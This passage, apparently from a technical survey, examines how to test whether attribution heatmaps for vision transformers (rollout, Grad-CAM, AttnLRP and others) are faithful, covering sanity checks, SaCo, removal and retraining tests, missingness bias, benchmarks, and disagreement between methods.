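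If a method gives only positive scores, as rollout and TransMM do, the share of patches with the wrong sign doesn't depend on the method's quality. If 60 of an image's 196 patches each raise the logit when hidden, rollout gets 31% of the signs wrong, and so does any other map that is positive everywhere. Checking only the highest-scoring patch in each image is more informative, because a good positive map can still give its highest score to a patch that supports the class.

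Conservation doesn't ensure correct signs. In the earlier example with (3, 4), setting x₂ to zero would raise the output, so x₂ should have a negative score. Gradient times input gives x₂ a negative score, although its scores don't add up to the output. Holding the length constant makes the scores add up but gives x₂ a score of zero.

The result also depends on how the experimenter hides a patch and on what else is visible. If a picture shows two similar dogs, hiding either one may leave the logit almost unchanged, even though both support the class.

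### What a pass establishes

A program could use the model's weights and the class name to seed a random number generator, then give every patch a random score. Its map would change completely with new weights, with a model trained on shuffled labels, and with another class, so it would pass all three checks even though the map contains no information about the image. The program would fail the sign check, because about half the signs would be wrong.

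Passing one of these checks therefore rules out only one defect. The weight test rules out a map that depends only on the image and the architecture, and the class check rules out a map that is the same for "elephant" and "zebra". Neither tests whether the map ranks the patches correctly. A correct sign shows whether a patch raises or lowers the logit, but not by how much.

A failure is more informative, but how much it matters depends on the use. Adebayo and colleagues propose rejecting a method when its output doesn't depend on something the task requires it to reflect. Rollout can't show why a model chose "zebra" over "elephant", but it can still give a rough estimate of how information moved between tokens. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomized is useless for finding errors in a model, however well it outlines the object.

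## Removing image regions to test whether a map is faithful

Removal tests directly check whether a map ranks the patches correctly, which the sanity checks don't, but the result depends a lot on how the patches are hidden. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that random maps did surprisingly well on the usual tests on transformers, and proposed a replacement.

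### Why removing regions one after another mixes up their effects

The usual test hides pixels cumulatively, adding more at each step. Wu and colleagues use the example of an elephant under an open sky, where the map ranks the elephant's body highest and the sky lowest. The test hides the sky only after everything else is hidden, so it never measures how much the sky matters while the elephant is visible.

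The first removals also largely determine the score. On a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, Wu and colleagues compared Transformer Attribution, raw attention and a map of random numbers. With all three, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it stayed low. The order in which the other 70% were removed therefore made almost no difference to the score, and all three maps scored high.

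A cumulative test also depends only on the order of the scores. Two maps that rank the regions the same way get the same result, even if one gives a region 90% of the total score and the other gives it barely more than its neighbors.

### How SaCo works

Wu and colleagues' alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo. It takes four steps:

1. Sort the pixels by score, cut them into K groups of equal size (usually 10), and add up the scores in each group.
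2. Hide one group at a time by replacing its pixels with the image's mean value, and record how far the probability of the predicted class drops.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score caused at least as large a drop, add the difference between the two scores. Otherwise, subtract it.
4. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences.

With sᵢ for the score of group *i*, this gives

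F = Σ ±(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|,

where both sums run over all pairs. F is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is in the wrong order. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and hiding them lowers the model's confidence by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Pair of scores | Difference | Drops in confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 0.5 and 0.1 | +3 |
| 6 and 1 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.2 | +5 |
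| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | −2 |

The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. It stays the same if the software rescales the map by multiplying all the scores by the same number. Wu and colleagues rejected using ratios instead of differences because the ratios would be enormous if rescaling pushed a group's score close to zero.

Stretching the map unevenly does change the coefficient. If the scores were 20, 3 and 1, the same drops would give (17 + 19 − 2) / 38 = 0.89, although the map contains the same mistake. SaCo therefore gives higher scores to maps that concentrate their total on one group, provided this group matters most. It also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. If the last two drops were 0.199 and 0.2, the pair would still subtract 2 from the numerator.

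As in the sign check, hiding only one of two similar dogs may barely change the model's output, so SaCo can penalize a map that correctly highlights both. A cumulative test handles this case better because it eventually hides both dogs.

### Ten methods and a map of random numbers

Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, using ImageNet and the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The methods were raw attention, rollout, TransMM, Transformer Attribution, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, three other forms of relevance propagation, and ATTCAT (attentive class activation tokens). They scored each method with SaCo and four cumulative measures, and added a control that gave every pixel a random score.

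On the cumulative measures, the random maps scored about as well as several published methods and sometimes beat Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT. These measures also gave conflicting rankings, with Integrated Gradients best on the three that remove the highest-scoring regions first and worst on the one that removes the lowest-scoring regions first. On SaCo, the random maps scored close to zero on every dataset, as they should, because chance decides which group in a pair causes the larger drop.

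The control probably made the older measures look worse than they are. Hiding a random tenth of the pixels replaces about 26 of the 256 pixels in every patch, so it damages the whole picture. An attention map scores whole patches, so hiding the top-scoring tenth leaves most patches untouched. Hiding patches in random order would have been a fairer comparison.

SaCo's rankings of single images correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the older measures, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. This shows that SaCo measures something different, though not necessarily correctly.

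Wu and colleagues also used SaCo to find out which parts of an attention-based method matter. The table gives averages over the three models on ImageNet.

| | Last layer only | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Attention with gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Adding gradients roughly doubled the score, while combining layers raised it less. Three of the four combinations are familiar methods: raw attention (0.18), rollout (0.25) and TransMM (0.46).

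The scores depend on the number of groups, however:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

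Most methods score lower with smaller groups. ATTCAT doesn't, and rises from sixth of the ten methods with 5 groups to second with 20, almost level with TransMM. A SaCo score therefore means little unless the paper also gives K, the number of groups. Ali and colleagues' method did no better than random numbers on SaCo, although it had been the best in their own tests, which were mostly on text.

### What later tests confirm

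Tests after 2024 mostly support the advantage of gradient-weighted methods over rollout. On ImageNet, Su and Luo report the same moderate gap between rollout and a relevance method as Leem and Seo. On a set of PASCAL VOC images with two classes, the gap was much larger (0.15 for rollout and 0.40 for the relevance method), probably because rollout isn't class-specific.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) also found Chefer and colleagues' relevance method among the best on ViT-B/16 and placed rollout in the middle. But the relevance method tied for first with a version of Integrated Gradients, a method that had scored only 0.16 on SaCo. That version used a baseline other than the usual all-zero image.

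*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applies SaCo beyond image classification, to a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video, and measures how much the predicted waveform changes when part of the clip is hidden. Other removal scores have been less useful. Nishankar and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods on one of them, Faithfulness Correlation (p = 0.57).

### Images with holes in them

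SaCo and the cumulative tests share a deeper problem. Both test the model on images with regions removed, which are usually unlike any it was trained on. A drop in confidence may therefore come from the missing evidence or from the strangeness of the image.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. When they blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm, the convolutional network ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they chose. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's wrong answers usually had little to do with what was still visible.

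This can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues computed maps with LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a linear formula to the resulting predictions. They then removed the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: the network's own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, the predictions changed about equally often whichever map they used.

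Other fills don't solve the problem. On convolutional networks, filling regions with the dataset's mean color, one random color per image or a random color for every pixel gave much the same results as filling them with black. Blurring caused less bias, but it leaves some information in the image. Jain and colleagues could often still tell roughly what an image showed after blurring all of it.

The fill also changes which method ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked attribution methods on a vision transformer using nine different fills. The deletion rankings varied too much to be reliable. Insertion, which starts from a fully hidden image and restores the highest-scoring regions first, was slightly more stable. Two papers that report deletion results may therefore disagree only because one filled the removed regions with gray and the other with blur.

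*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that a linear correction of the model's output logits was enough to reduce the bias in its experiments, but warns that this may not work as well for every kind of model.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Another solution is to train a new network on the damaged images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) that does this. ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-scoring pixels with the mean color, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified training images. Because this network was trained on images with similar gaps, low accuracy on the modified test images probably means that the missing pixels contained useful information.

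When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A retrained network reached 63.5% on images with the same proportion of pixels replaced, so most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

They also built a small example with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. Accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone when they retrained the model.

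By this standard, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random order on three image datasets. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did much better. The test takes a lot of computation because several new networks must be trained for every method and every level of removal. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each combination, so testing 18 methods at five levels would take 450 training runs per dataset.

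A more basic weakness of ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. For the Fisher-vector model that recognized horses by a tag in the corner of the picture, a faithful map highlights the tag. If ROAR removes the tag and trains a new model, that model can learn to recognize the horse itself, and accuracy may hardly drop. The faithful map would then fail the test, and a map that highlights the horse could pass.

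*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves a similar point using an example where the input is two random bits and the label always equals the first. A map that always marks the first bit gets the best possible ROAR score, even though it contains no information about which bit the model uses.

They also found that smoothing a finished map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though smoothing can't add information about the model. The shape of the removed area explains much of this improvement. On a dataset of bird species, networks retrained with half of the pixels missing reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Attention maps for vision transformers consist of whole patches, so they may score better on ROAR than pixel-level gradients for reasons unrelated to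 faithfulness.

Hesse and colleagues use a milder form of retraining. They divide the image into 16 regions and fine-tune one model on ImageNet, replacing one random region in half of the training images. Because the region is chosen at random, the gap can't reveal the class, whereas in ROAR a bird-shaped hole may still let the network recognize a bird. They use the same model to test every method, hiding one region at a time and computing the rank correlation between the drops in the logit and the regions' scores.

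Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on images with missing regions raised its accuracy from 57.9% to 64.6% when the most damaging region was hidden, so some of the original drop occurred because the model hadn't been trained on such images. On ResNet-50, fine-tuning also changed the top-ranked method from Grad-CAM and its variants to Integrated Gradients. After fine-tuning, the choice of fill hardly affected the ranking of methods, since the rankings with random values and blur had correlations of at least 0.96 with the zero-fill ranking.

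The best ordinary method on ResNet-50 reached a correlation of only 0.25. The built-in maps of BagNet-33, a network designed to combine evidence from small parts of the image, reached 0.80, so a good map can evidently score well on this test. As with SaCo, smaller regions made the task harder, and with 64 regions most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

### Leaving out the patch tokens

A vision transformer can process an image with a patch removed, without replacing the patch's pixels, because attention can handle any number of tokens. After the model has added the position vectors, Jain and colleagues drop the tokens of the patches they want to remove, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

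Dropping a token and making its patch black have different effects. Suppose the class token gives three patches attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first patch's token is dropped, the softmax divides all the weight between the other two, giving 0.6 and 0.4. If the patch is black instead, its token still receives some of the weight, supplies a value vector, and influences the other tokens.

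When tokens were dropped, the transformer ViT-S kept its original prediction on most images even with large parts missing, and its mistakes were usually related to the right answer. Removing regions based on its own LIME map now changed the predictions faster than using the other three maps did. Blacking out patches biased ViT-S less than ResNet-50, but more than dropping tokens did.

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half of the patches missing. ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S behaved almost exactly as before. They conclude that transformers don't need ROAR's retraining, so researchers can test the original model instead of a retrained one.

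*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and claims that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias. This is too strong, because ordinary training always uses the full set of tokens, so a partial set is also unfamiliar to the model. The positions of the remaining tokens also still reveal the shape of the removed region. Dropping tokens can remove only whole patches, and it would need changes for models like Swin that depend on a complete grid.

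### When the model can do without any patch

SaCo can mislead when a model copes well with missing patches. Suppose hiding the three earlier groups, with scores of 6, 3 and 1, lowers the model's confidence by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 respectively. Every pair is in the wrong order, so SaCo is −1, the worst possible score, even though the model hardly reacted. Over many images, such tiny differences are mostly noise, and the average SaCo for any map moves toward zero.

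Cumulative tests have a related problem, because deletion can penalize a map heavily for one misplaced patch. If a model can recognize a dog from any one of 20 patches out of 196, a perfect map ranks those 20 first, and the prediction fails at step 20. If another map ranks 19 of them first but the last one 100th, the prediction doesn't fail until step 100. That one error moves the result about halfway from perfect to random, since with a random order the prediction would fail at about step 188 on average. Insertion is more forgiving because restoring any of the 20 patches is enough, but for the same reason it can't test whether the map ranks the other 19 highly.

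On a fragile model, by contrast, removing any region ruins the prediction, so confidence falls quickly whatever the order of removal, and even a random map gets a good deletion score. Raw removal scores therefore can't show whether one model's maps are more faithful than another's. Hesse and colleagues add that changing only a model's confidence can change its score in a cumulative test.

Comparing each map with a random map on the same model corrects for some of this. *EvalAttAI* (2023) did so when it compared robust and ordinary models on CIFAR-10. Suppose a fragile model has a deletion score of 0.10 with the real map and 0.15 with a random one, and a robust model has scores of 0.50 and 0.80. Lower is better, so the raw scores favor the fragile model, but the real map improves on the random one by 0.05 on the fragile model and 0.30 on the robust one.

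The choice of correction can also change the result. *Sparse but Not Simpler* tested networks that were trained on a larger model's outputs after most of their weights were removed. Their insertion scores improved when measured as a gain over random maps, but got worse when divided by the network's confidence in the complete image.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much these choices matter. Their model classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. A vision transformer processes each slice, and a second transformer combines the slices. They tested seven attribution methods on 116 scans and hid patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a single value: "black" or "white", both far outside the range of real scans, or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking,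 blocks attention to a patch and so has much the same effect as dropping its token.

The table shows deletion scores for maps of a particular class, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is rollout with gradient-weighted attention maps, and HiResCAM is the version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Way of hiding | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
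|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With attention masking, all of these methods clearly beat a random order, but with black patches none appears clearly better than chance, and HiResCAM appears slightly worse. As the random row shows, black patches lower the model's confidence so much that the order of removal hardly matters, while attention masking lowers it far less when the patches are unimportant. Filling with the lowest intensity worked nearly as well as attention masking, perhaps because dark areas are common in MRI scans.

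Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of the methods also changes, but the evidence for this is weak for the top two. Gradient Attention Rollout is ahead with black and Grad-CAM with white, and the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The paper also reports two different GMAR scores for the same attention masking test, about 0.41 in the table for that test and about 0.45 in another.

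Switching from deletion to insertion changes the conclusions again. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.637, Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621 and HiResCAM 0.583, all clearly above the 0.505 for a random order. GMAR and Grad-SAM, another method that weights attention by gradients, scored about 0.53, which is within the margin of error of the random score.

Class-specific maps may have an advantage over raw attention and rollout simply because they use information about which class to explain. To test this, Poolpol and colleagues made the gradient methods independent of class by using absolute gradients and averaging the maps over all three classes. Gradient Attention Rollout's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as last-layer attention (0.407) and ordinary rollout (0.413). Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, which was not clearly better than random.

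This suggests that gradients may have doubled the SaCo score in Wu and colleagues' ablation largely because they make the map specific to a class, and not because they trace information through the model more accurately. Combining layers didn't help on the MRI scans either, since rollout was no better than last-layer attention. But averaging over classes and discarding signs may also damage a good map, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their versions are the best possible.

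They recommend using attention masking for transformers, comparing class-specific maps separately from other maps, and running a quantitative test before anyone uses a heatmap to interpret a scan. They prefer attention masking partly because it separates the attribution methods more clearly. Clearer separation doesn't prove that the test is accurate, since a biased test can separate methods too, but masking also avoids putting artificial values into the scan. The rankings may not carry over to other models, because the study used a single model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

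## Thirteen methods on eight models: how far the explanations disagree

Poolpol and colleagues compared attribution methods on a single model. In an August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues applied 13 methods to eight pretrained classifiers. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always explained the predicted class, and processed every heatmap the same way. Only the method and the model varied, so the benchmark can show whether a method that does well on one model also does well on another.

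Six of the methods use gradients with respect to the pixels, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Four others are Grad-CAM, its later variant Grad-CAM++, rollout and AttnLRP. The remaining three (LIME, occlusion and RISE) only change the input. Occlusion slides a gray square over the image, and RISE averages thousands of random masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.

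The models include one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and one ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The other six are newer designs: Swin, PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. None of these six has a class token, and the AttnLRP software has no rules for their kinds of attention, so rollout and AttnLRP have results only for ViT-B/16.

### Results on the ordinary vision transformer

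The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16. The first column gives the pointing game score, using a box around the object. The second gives a stricter score based on the object's exact outline, and the benchmark reports it only for some methods. The last column measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower values mean more stable maps.

| Method | Highest point in the box | Score inside the outline | Instability |
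|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | | 0.93 |
| RISE | 0.73 | | 0.19 |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | |

Rollout's highest point falls in the box hardly more often than a random point does. Grad-CAM's falls in the box almost every time, but 44% of its score lies outside the object. The gap between the two columns is even larger on Swin, where Grad-CAM's highest point is in the box in every image but only 51% of its score is on the object. Swin's last feature map is a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, which is too coarse to follow an outline.

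Rollout is by far the most stable method, but its maps are nearly flat. RISE, the second most stable, produces even flatter maps. Stability alone doesn't make a method useful, since a method that gave every patch the same score for every image would be perfectly stable.

Before computing any of the measures, Nishankar and colleagues replaced every score with its absolute value, which probably puts some methods at a disadvantage. AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients give negative scores to evidence against the class, so the highest point of their processed maps can be a patch that lowered the logit. Grad-CAM is unaffected because it produces no negative scores.

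### Do rankings carry over to other models?

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the box test on each model, then computed the rank correlation for every pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. A good result on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a transformer.

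The figure probably exaggerates how much the methods' quality changes, because the box test is easy. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92, so a difference of a point or two can move a method several places. The figure also covers only localization and doesn't measure how similar two methods' heatmaps are for the same image.

Some of the changes between models are large. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50 and 1.00 on three of the newer models, but 0.70 and 0.55 on the two EfficientViTs. On the larger EfficientViT, it placed 27% of its score on the object by the stricter outline measure, compared with 18% for a random map and 57% for VarGrad, a gradient method.

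Two papers with overlapping authors explain this failure differently. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues state that EfficientViT's linear attention leaves no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found a 7 by 7 feature map, the same resolution as Swin's. But its values varied much less across the map, with a standard deviation of 29% of the mean, compared with 56% for Swin. They think linear attention spreads information over the whole image, so Grad-CAM's peak no longer lands on the object.

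The benchmark's account is better, because Grad-CAM couldn't have produced any score, including the 0.55, without a feature map. But the measurement covers only 20 images, and it shows only that the flat feature map and the misplaced peak occur together, not that one causes the other.

### Why Grad-CAM++ breaks down

Grad-CAM weights a channel by its average gradient. Grad-CAM++ replaces this with a weighted average, in which the weight of a position is

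α = D₂ / (2D₂ + S · D₃).

D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the logit with respect to the channel's value at that position, and S is the sum of the channel over all positions. The denominator can come close to zero. If D₂ is 1, the weight is 10 when S · D₃ is −1.9, 100 when it is −1.99, and −100 when it is −2.01. A change to the image too small to see can therefore change the whole map.

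Nishankar and colleagues repeated the stability test on 100 images. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median instability of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1, because a few images had very high values, up to 523. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM++ produced a constant map for 78 of the 100 images. On Swin and PVT-v2, it was as stable as Grad-CAM.

They attribute the difference to attention. In ViT-B/16, all patches share one softmax on their way to the class token, which means many terms with different signs could cancel in the denominator. They expect the denominator to stay away from zero in Swin and PVT-v2 because these models restrict or shrink attention.

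This explanation can apply only to ViT-B/16, where the software reads the tokens before the last attention step. On the other models it reads the final feature map, and no attention comes between that map and the logit, so using local or global attention should not affect the derivatives. Something else must cause the constant maps on MaxViT, but the benchmark does not include measurements of the denominator that could identify it.

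### A faithfulness test that measures mostly noise

The benchmark also includes Faithfulness Correlation, the measure on which the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). Every average was between −0.07 and 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

The test's settings explain much of this. For each image, the test hid 20 random sets of 224 pixels, one set at a time. Each set is less than half a percent of the image's 50,176 pixels, so the model barely reacts. With only 20 sets, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 1/√19 = 0.23. The typical spread between images in the benchmark was also 0.23, about what the test would give if it compared the scores with random numbers.

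The result therefore doesn't show that all the methods are equally faithful or unfaithful. Šula's maps of chest X-rays scored between 0.31 and 0.44 on a version of this test that hides patches, so the measure can work with other settings. Nishankar and colleagues didn't try other settings, and they limit their conclusion to the ones they used.

A second faithfulness measure, which hides pixels in larger groups, separated the methods somewhat better, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The measure also gave contradictory scores for Grad-CAM, 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT.

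### What the benchmark can't separate

The eight models differ in design but also in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain some of the differences between them. With so few models, two methods' average ranks must differ by more than five places out of 11 for the gap to be statistically significant. The benchmark was run once, with a single random seed. Most of the photographs show one large object near the center.

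The precision of the scores is also unclear. The HiLRP paper repeats most of the benchmark's box scores in a table but reports that they come from 100 images, not 1,000. For AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, it gives 0.78 instead of 0.83. With 100 images, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the order of methods with similar scores may be due to chance.

### Rollout on silicon wafers

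The benchmark gives little reason to use rollout unless stability is the main concern, but *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, from May 2026, reports much better results for rollout. The study trained classifiers to recognize patterns, such as a ring or a scratch, in diagrams that mark the failed chips on a silicon wafer. It then ran a deletion test that set pixels to zero, where lower scores are better.

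Rollout scored 0.21 on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Grad-CAM scored 0.43 on a small Swin and about 0.5 on two convolutional networks. Removal scores from different models aren't directly comparable, but here a random removal order scored nearly the same on all four models, between 0.48 and 0.51, so the gap is unlikely to come from one model being more fragile.

The study explains the gap with its native-readout hypothesis, which holds that an explanation should be more faithful if it uses the operations that carry information to the model's decision, as rollout does with attention. To test this, the study applied Grad-CAM to the same ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM scored 0.49, compared with 0.22 for rollout and 0.48 for a random order.

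Grad-CAM's poor result may be due to the choice of layer, so it may not be strong evidence against the method. The study took Grad-CAM's values from the last layer. If it used that layer's output, the gradients at the patches are zero and the map is blank, so it can't do better than chance. One of the paper's figures does show a blank Grad-CAM map for this model. The benchmark avoided this problem by using the tokens at the start of the last layer.

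Comparing the attention-based methods with each other is more convincing. The last layer's attention alone scored 0.37 on average, so multiplying the attention maps of all the layers did improve the result on these wafers.

The ranking of the methods changed with how pixels were hidden and with the task. The last column of the table covers MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products such as carpets and metal nuts, where the models had to tell good items from defective ones.

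| Model and method | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Products, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

On a wafer diagram, zero is the value of the empty background, so setting pixels to zero is a reasonable way to remove failed chips. Blurring a small cluster of failed chips can leave a smudge that the model still recognizes. This would worsen the score of a map that correctly picks out the cluster, so the first column is probably the better test for wafers.

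The reversal on the product photographs is harder to interpret. The models were pretrained on ImageNet, each was then trained only once, and ViT-Tiny was the least accurate. The study reports no result for a random removal order on these photographs and didn't run Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, so rollout's poor score could come from the method, the model or the task. Rollout's maps also overlapped most with the defects, at 0.24 compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for Grad-CAM, even though they did worst in the removal test.

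RISE was the best method on wafers, scoring between 0.09 and 0.13 on every model. On the product photographs, it beat rollout on ViT-Tiny but did worse than Grad-CAM on the other three models. RISE therefore can't serve as a dependable standard for judging the other methods, even though it uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

### Two medical comparisons

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. They conclude that Grad-CAM was consistently better on all four of their models. Their own deletion scores, where lower is better, show otherwise:

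| Images and method | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Blood cells, Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Ultrasound, Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Grad-CAM won on DeiT and DINO and lost on ViT and Swin, for both kinds of image. It did better on insertion, losing only on Swin with blood cells. Barekatain and Glocker also call DINO the most explainable of the models because it had the best Grad-CAM scores. Without a random-order baseline for each model, those scores could also mean that DINO's predictions depend on fewer pixels.

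*Benchmarking Explainable AI Methods for Vision Transformer-based Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis* (Cascone, Campiglia and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on a single transformer that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Grad-CAM had the best balance in detecting the lesions that experts had marked, raw attention traced their shapes best, and Attention Guided CAM agreed best with the model's predictions. The study found that how well a method located lesions was partly independent of how reliably it reflected the model.

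### Measuring disagreement between two maps

The comparisons so far rank methods by a score. A more immediate problem for someone with two heatmaps of the same image is that they may highlight different things. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about such disagreements. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

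Nearly all of the interviewees considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top-k(A) ∩ top-k(B)| / k.

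Three stricter measures count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign, or both. For example, with *k* = 4, the top patches in order might be P1 (+), P2 (+), P3 (−) and P4 (+) in one map and P1 (+), P2 (−), P5 (+) and P3 (−) in the other. The maps share P1, P2 and P3, so feature agreement is 3/4. P1 and P2 have the same rank in both maps, so rank agreement is 2/4. P1 and P3 have the same sign, so sign agreement is also 2/4. Only P1 matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/4.

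The last two measures apply to any set of features the user chooses. One is the rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

These measures are easy to misread on images. Two random rankings of 196 patches share on average only 5% of their top ten, so an agreement of 0.4 is far above chance. Feature agreement also counts only identical patches, so two maps that highlight neighboring patches on the same dog's ear score zero, although a person would say they agree.

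Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or didn't know what to do. The data scientists worked in technology and finance, so doctors or engineers might respond differently, but they wouldn't find a better rule in the medical or industrial comparisons.

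*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods agree about it. This hides the disagreement, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can agree because both highlight edges. The training also changes the model, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to explain the model they already have.

### Where the disagreement comes from

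Some of the disagreement comes from the software. Nishankar and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 as 1.94 with the standard package and 0.27 with their own short version, and they attribute the difference to the implementation and the choice of layer. In their tests, rollout took 41 milliseconds per image, about the same as many gradient methods, but Cascone and colleagues found it too slow for interactive use. Wall and colleagues' audit showed that papers rarely give enough detail for readers to trace such differences.

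The choice of measure matters as much. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scores best on localization and rollout scores best on stability, but rollout comes last on the benchmark's second faithfulness measure. Even measures of the same property can conflict. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heatmaps with records of where people looked. For one type of model, the heatmaps and gaze records covered almost exactly the same area, but their correlation was close to zero. This can happen because maps that spread over the whole image always overlap, wherever their peaks are.

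The methods would disagree even with identical software and a perfect measure, because they estimate different things. Rollout estimates flow, the plain gradient measures sensitivity, and Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP are meant to estimate contributions. In a small enough model, we can write out the difference exactly.

### Attention and gradients in a one-layer model

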